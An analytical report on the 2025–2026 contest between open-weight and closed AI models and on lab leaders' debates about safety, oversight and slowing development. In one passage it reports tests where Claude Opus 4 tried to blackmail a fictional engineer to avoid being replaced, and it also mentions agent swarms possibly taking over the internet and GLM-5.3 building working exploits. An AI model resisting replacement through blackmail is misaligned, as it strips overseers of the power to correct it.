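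High spending doesn't prove that the companies needed to spend so much. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Moonshot was competing with OpenAI and Anthropic using "far, far fewer resources". He thinks this is partly because catching up costs less than discovering what works. If so, a company can stay a few months behind the frontier fairly cheaply, but only while others pay to advance the frontier.

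### gpt-oss and the case for American open models

DeepSeek also changed the debate about openness. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported on 1 February that OpenAI's chief executive wanted a new open-source strategy. OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion and needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

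Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* presented the release as part of the US race with China. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on an American open AI stack "based on democratic values". Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, warned that Chinese firms could otherwise dominate with open models optimized for Huawei's chips. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face called the release "critically important".

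The story's opening claim, that the models propelled the United States forward in its race with China, comes from "industry leaders", most of whom stood to gain. Hugging Face hosts open models. Box sells software with AI features and benefits when models get cheaper. David Brown, a vice president at Amazon's cloud business, also praised the models, which Amazon could now offer for the first time and would charge customers to run. In the web story, Brown expected them to deliver five times as much performance for the price as DeepSeek's model. The AI+ version the next morning said only that customers would pay half or less of what competing models cost. The developer Simon Willison, who had no comparable stake, was also impressed, particularly by what models of that size could do.

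Later measurements are less favorable to gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's closed o4-mini, to which Brown had compared it, scores 146.9, and Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B, released eleven days before gpt-oss, scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap, so Qwen's lead is uncertain, but the scores provide no evidence that OpenAI had retaken first place among open models.

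The larger argument is that Chinese open models will become the world's default if America does not release good ones. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues this by comparing open models to open-source software, on which American companies and agencies built much of what they use. It says American leadership will depend more on a strong open ecosystem than on any one frontier model.

Businesses want cheap models they can control, and many have chosen Chinese ones. The agent company Lindy moved entirely to DeepSeek V4 in June 2026 and cited savings in the millions. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were already shifting to Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared. OpenAI had released gpt-oss before they shifted, so having an American open model available is evidently not enough to prevent this. The model has to be as good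 as Chinese ones for the price, and its developer has to keep improving it. OpenAI would not commit to a schedule for further open models. Meta's Muse Spark Open, from October 2026, is a stronger American candidate but is still behind the best Chinese models.

The harm a Chinese default would do is less clear. In an AI+ test on 31 January 2025, DeepSeek's own app refused to say what happened in China on 4 June 1989, while the same company's model on the American service Perplexity described the Tiananmen Square massacre. Axios also noted that the app sends data to China and the American-hosted versions do not. A company that downloads the weights therefore avoids the most obvious problems, and DeepSeek cannot take the model back. Other problems could remain in the weights, and James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, told Krywko that outsiders "might not know what's in there". Levie's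 point about Huawei is the most convincing part of the case, because models designed for Chinese chips would help China sell those chips.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the remaining gap

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Lambert called it "clearly the strongest open model ever released". It placed third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that "no one" used R1 for economically valuable work, while K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. "No one" is surely an exaggeration, but the comparison explains why the second shock mattered more to American companies' sales.

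Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about three to nine months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates another from Artificial Analysis's scores.

| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
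| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 months |
| June 2026 | Axios, quoting an unnamed executive | "State of the art" | About 9 months |
| July 2026 | Interconnects | Kimi K3 and the frontier | 3 to 5 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3 the best open model | 6 to 7 months |

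The rows measure different skills, so they do not form a trend. Epoch AI's two general estimates are the most comparable pair, and they do not support the idea that open models were catching up in the months before K3. The later, longer gaps come from narrow tests. For most purposes, "three to seven months, depending on the task" is about as precise an estimate as anyone can give.

A gap of 3.4 months means that a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's score 3.4 months earlier, not that Z.ai will match today's best closed model in 3.4 months. When yaroslavvb made the calculation, GLM-5.2 scored 51, well behind the leader, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

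### Ball's case against open weights

The day after Moonshot announced K3, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published a post on X, which onusoz (2026) reproduced. Ball thought K3 was very good, roughly level with the best public models of early 2026, and did not think distillation could explain its performance. He nevertheless called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI down.

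The reasoning is that frontier companies invest huge sums because they expect to charge for the results. If a free model nearly as good appears a few months later, those companies can't charge as much, and investors put less money into the next model. Ball also predicted that a world dominated by open weights would probably end in "full AI communism", in which nobody can make a business of selling models and the state provides them as public infrastructure.

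Lambert agrees that strong open models reduce the profits closed companies can reinvest and make it harder for them to raise money. But he thinks this is good for society, because cheap models spread through the economy, power becomes less concentrated, and everyone has more time to deal with dangerous new capabilities. The two disagree about whether the fastest possible progress at the frontier is desirable.

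Stout also disputes the economics. Linux is free, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it, so value can move elsewhere without investment stopping. Stout further argues, against Ball, that if customers will pay for frontier models, free substitutes are little threat, and if they won't, they have decided that those models are not worth the price.

Customers might pay a great deal for the best model, but only for the few months before an open one catches up, which may be too short to recover the cost of training it. New versions of Linux never required a multibillion-dollar training run. The disagreement is therefore about how much a short lead is worth, and so far it seems to be worth a lot. Anthropic took in an estimated $17 billion in the quarter when K3 came out. One quarter is little evidence, though, since large customers take time to switch.

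Ball's argument that lower profits would lead to state ownership is much weaker. Stout points out that private companies and individuals supply open-source software, which is a public good. Moonshot still sells subscriptions and access to its models. Ball wrote that every advocate of open weights eventually concedes the point about the state, but Lambert and Stout do not.

Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, pointed out that Ball's employer would profit from less open competition. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who defends open weights, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their competitors. His motives need the same scrutiny, because he reportedly has stakes in nearly 500 companies with ties to AI. OpenAI's official position was milder than Ball's. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quoted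 a spokesperson who said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". Axios reported on 27 July that OpenAI had since signed an industry letter backing open weights and Anthropic had not, so the earlier headline about a united front was wrong within a week and may have been wrong from the start.

Ball also thought that models like K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous, but expected that to change as open models improved. That change may have begun by the autumn. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Stout would rather police access to closed models and keep open ones available to defenders. Policing access would help with distillation, which happens through a company's service, but a company cannot monitor what people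 do with GLM-5.3 on their own machines.

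## What executives said about safety and speed

Ina Fried interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI in January 2024 and Sarah Bird of Microsoft in December 2025, and discussed the risks of their products with both. Axios also interviewed leaders of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft's AI division about the safety trade-off, though Fried may not have conducted those interviews. In September 2026, Fried and two colleagues reported that people at the labs wanted someone else to slow them down.

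### The interviews

Altman spoke to Fried at Axios House in Davos on 17 January 2024, two months after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated him amid a dispute over growth and guardrails. According to Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024), his top priority was launching the next big model. He expected future products to adapt to each user's values, which would make "a lot of people uncomfortable". He thought OpenAI would have to tolerate some uses it disliked, but should not accommodate a country that wanted gay people killed. OpenAI had decided to allow military use, and he said it would have to "start slowly on" many things in that area. He discussed the dangers of what customers and governments might do with the tool, and Axios noted that he had also said AI could destroy humanity.

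Four months later, Fried opened an issue of AI+ that led with Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024). It reported that all of Altman's competitors now shared his belief in releasing AI quickly so that society could benefit from and adapt to it. The headline was fair in 2024, but two years later some of the same companies were asking for a slowdown.

Fried interviewed Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, on stage at the Axios AI+ Summit in San Francisco on 4 December 2025. They discussed people who treat a chatbot as a companion. Bird saw "so much potential upside" but said Microsoft had to think about controls and guardrails, because an experience that suits one person might be wrong for another, according to Axios' *Benchmarks won't decide AI's winners* (2025). Bird did not name a particular guardrail in the published remarks.

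The headline of another story from that interview, Axios' *AI customers demand responsible development, Microsoft exec says* (2025), suggests that safety can help a company compete. That is plausible for Microsoft's business customers, who have their own lawyers and care about their reputations, but less so for companion chatbots. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that the big companies had at first avoided selling chatbots as companions because it was "so dicey". But people who like a chatbot for work want to use it for everything else, and a company that refuses to offer companionship may lose them.

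At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He said rules had to be international because otherwise "you'll get nations competing". The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement on safety. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on stage at the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). In the same story, Shane Legg, another senior DeepMind scientist, said safety had become "a bad word in a certain political sphere".

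Google had also just dropped a ban on military uses from its AI principles. Hassabis told Axios that Google's values had not changed, but that capable models were now available from many suppliers and Western democracies were under threat. By his account, Google relaxed a limit partly because other companies already had the technology, which is a small example of the problem he was warning about.

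Anthropic's leaders faced questions at their developer conference on 22 May 2025, after tests in which Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Jan Leike, Anthropic's head of safety work, said that after the company's fixes "we ended up in a really good spot", according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). In a separate session, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that once models could threaten humanity, testing would not be enough, and developers would have to understand how the models worked well enough to be certain they would never cause harm. He thought no model yet posed that threat. Amodei's 2026 proposals for outside evaluators and mandatory tests fall well short of this very demanding standard.

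Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, rejected the idea of a race altogether in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). He wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, but not "subject to no constraints", and conceded that the balance was "a difficult one to manage". He also said that Microsoft was pursuing, and should pursue, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better versions of themselves. Microsoft expected to need another year or two to produce frontier models, so Suleyman gave up little by rejecting the race at that stage.

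By 2 September 2026, Altman sounded quite different from when Fried met him in Davos. He told Maria Curi and a colleague at the G20 innovation summit that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" (Axios, 2026). He also said he had expected Congress to pass a basic framework for advanced AI after he first testified in 2023. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) pointed out that some regulation could help the leading labs by making it harder for smaller competitors to keep up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day.

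### The argument of 9 September

Curi, Madison Mills and Fried described the labs' predicament in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, published on 9 September 2026. Put as an argument, the position they reported is:

1. Faster progress raises the risk that developers lose control of their models.
2. A lab that slows down alone falls behind rivals that do not.
3. So restraint has to come from outside the individual lab, through governments, independent institutions or rivals acting together.

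The story relies mainly on people inside the labs when it discusses the risk of losing control of AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, and monitoring means noticing when it does not. Pachocki was objecting to maximum speed rather than calling for a stop.

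Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving the company, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

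Hubinger's figure deserves attention because he knows the technical work and had nothing obvious to gain by embarrassing his employer. It is still a personal judgment, and the story gives no calculation behind it. It also doesn't compare the risk at the present pace with the risk at a slower one. If the danger would be nearly as great after a year's delay, slowing down would achieve little. Better evidence that speed adds to the risk is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", and two days later announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. If each model helps to produce the next one sooner, researchers have less time to find its flaws.

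Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in June that the industry's predictions were too grandiose. He expected AI to transform the economy over 25 years, "not two-and-a-half", according to Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026). He may well be right about jobs, but a slow transformation would not rule out developers losing control of their systems, because a dangerous system could cause great harm long before most companies had reorganized their work around AI. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was crowding out discussion of harms that already exist, including the use of AI in killing people in war. ABC News carried the story as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Hers is a good objection to the labs' priorities, though both kinds of risk could be serious.

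Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, made the labs' argument about falling behind, but applied it to countries. On 8 September he said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. By this reasoning, the United States cannot slow down because China won't, just as OpenAI cannot because Anthropic won't, and an American law that slowed development would still be unilateral.

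But Bessent's argument assumes that the United States has no lead it could safely use up. Amodei answered it four days later by accepting a limit. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led those in authoritarian countries, above all China (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). That lead is perhaps three to seven months over the best Chinese open-weight models. When the leaders slow down, the companies behind them may also slow down a little because they have fewer discoveries to copy. Bessent's objection is therefore strong against a year-long pause but weak against one of a few weeks.

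Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, responded to the conclusion that restraint must come from outside by accusing tech companies of hypocrisy. He wrote that they have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite", and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that the company had no formal policy on reporting serious incidents and that he wanted one. OpenAI said it was working on one, which is welcome but does not answer the complaint about lobbying.

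Smith had raised the same suspicion in June, recalling social media companies that asked for legislation and then opposed every bill. If Bores is right about OpenAI, though, the case for outside restraint gets stronger, because a company that lobbies against audits is unlikely to impose strict ones on itself. His evidence also weakens the idea that the labs should write the rules.

Experts, analysts and former government evaluators also told the Associated Press later that month that they thought the companies were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, just before midterm elections and planned stock market listings. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The suspicion about stock listings fits OpenAI less well than Anthropic, because Altman had said in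 an interview released on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 and had too much safety work to do first.

The labs had proposed outside bodies with real power. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a standards body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that regulates American brokers under government supervision. Labs would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, frontier models would have to pass the tests before deployment in the United States, and the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Amodei preferred a government agency like the one that regulates aviation.

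Hassabis wanted a majority of independent board members, which partly addresses the worry that the industry would regulate itself. But his plan was a big departure from his position in Paris, where he said that rules had to be international. An American body could keep a Chinese model off the American market, but it could not stop people from downloading the weights once the developer had published them.

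### Slowing down alone

OpenAI had slowed some of its work on its own before the story of 9 September. It announced on 18 August that it was pausing some model development over safety concerns, four days after Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. "But neither is stopping", Axios wrote in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI released Astra, which it had delayed because of cybersecurity risks, sixteen days after the announcement.

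Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested in the same story that slowing down may help a company as well as hurt it. He said that without the pause, more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. Several senior people in safety and ethics had already gone. Labs compete for researchers as well as customers, so a reputation for recklessness can hurt a company even in a race. Smith's advice to people who wanted a global treaty was to "take your foot off the accelerator yourself".

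The leaders of four labs endorsed a slower pace on Saturday 12 September, according to Berkowitz. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, warning that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. An hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI and sells data center capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30, and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

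*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes three steps that Amodei proposed. Companies would bring in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek cooperation from authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and promised evaluators the same access as employees, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators access.

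Nobody agreed on a speed limit that day, and Hassabis and Musk made no specific commitment in their posts, so Berkowitz's conclusion that industry moguls had "vowed to limit themselves" is too strong. An evaluator with full access can report that a company is moving too fast, but cannot make it slow down. Trump adviser David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the appeal was just a bid for regulatory capture. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic.

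Mills was also skeptical in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026). She cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and reasoned that the labs must outpace competitors to earn a return on that spending. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told her that companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models, which would force a slowdown.

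OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed development modestly. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after a security failure in its own systems. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

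These decisions disprove the claim that "no lab can slow alone" if it means that a lab cannot slow at all, and they partly meet Sacks's dare. But they don't show whether a lab can slow down for long. Lotz doesn't say when Anthropic would otherwise have started training, so the length of the delay is unknown. The 14-day wait is short compared with a lead of several months, and it restricts only one use of a new model. Both companies acknowledged that delay puts a lab at a competitive disadvantage.

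OpenAI and Anthropic were still ahead of Google on Artificial Analysis's index in mid-November, but the rankings did not yet reflect the effects of slowing down, because a delay in training today's largest models would affect products released months later. Both companies also slowed down while near the top. A lab that was losing customers would face a harder choice, and Axios' coverage of these events does not mention Google or SpaceX announcing comparable training delays. Labs may therefore be able to pause for a few weeks without outside restraint, but need it for a pause long enough to solve the problems Pachocki and Hubinger described.

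### Spreading powerful AI or containing it

Slowing AI development would not settle who should have access to powerful models once they exist. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described a month in which the industry offered competing answers to that question.

| Date | Who | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A standards body to test frontier models before release |
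| 24 July | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Support for open models, which also help cybersecurity defenders |
| 27 July | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Mandatory safety tests, tighter controls on chips and on distillation |
| 28 July | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Wide access to "personal superintelligence" |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs | International tools for slowing development deliberately |

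The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", did not commit their companies. Axios blurred the distinction between employees and companies on 19 August when it wrote that "all the frontier AI companies" had joined in signing it. Berkowitz later noted that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown.

Huang and Zuckerberg feared that a few companies and governments would control AI, while Amodei and the petition's supporters feared that dangerous capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. Both fears are reasonable, and they call for different remedies. Giving more people a powerful model makes it harder for one company to dominate, but more people might then misuse it.

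The disagreement is partly about whether wide access helps defenders as much as attackers. Defenders can use an open model to find weaknesses in their own systems, and Akshay Krishnaswamy of Palantir told Mills that open models are one way to scale AI safely. But attackers need only one unfixed weakness, and defenders aren't protected until they install their fixes. Hassabis warned in July that within 18 months open models could contain cyber capabilities and much graver biological and nuclear threats.

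Developers cannot recall weights after publishing them, so they have a good reason to test first. Meta says safety is one reason it holds back some of its models. But concentrated power can also be hard to reverse, so keeping weights secret permanently is not automatically the cautious choice.

The two camps were closer than Axios' contrast between spreading and containing suggests. Amodei stopped short of calling for a blanket ban on open weights. Google signed Huang's letter supporting them ten days after Hassabis proposed tests for both open and closed models. A model that passed could still be open, so the conflict would come when a strong open model failed and someone had to decide whether its developer could publish it anyway.

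Altman wanted governments to make that kind of decision. OpenAI supported open models while selling closed ones, and its researchers had helped shape the employees' petition. Axios reported that Altman had discussed with the White House how to build tools for slowing AI development if the government ever chose to. In September President Trump repeated that he would not slow AI development down.
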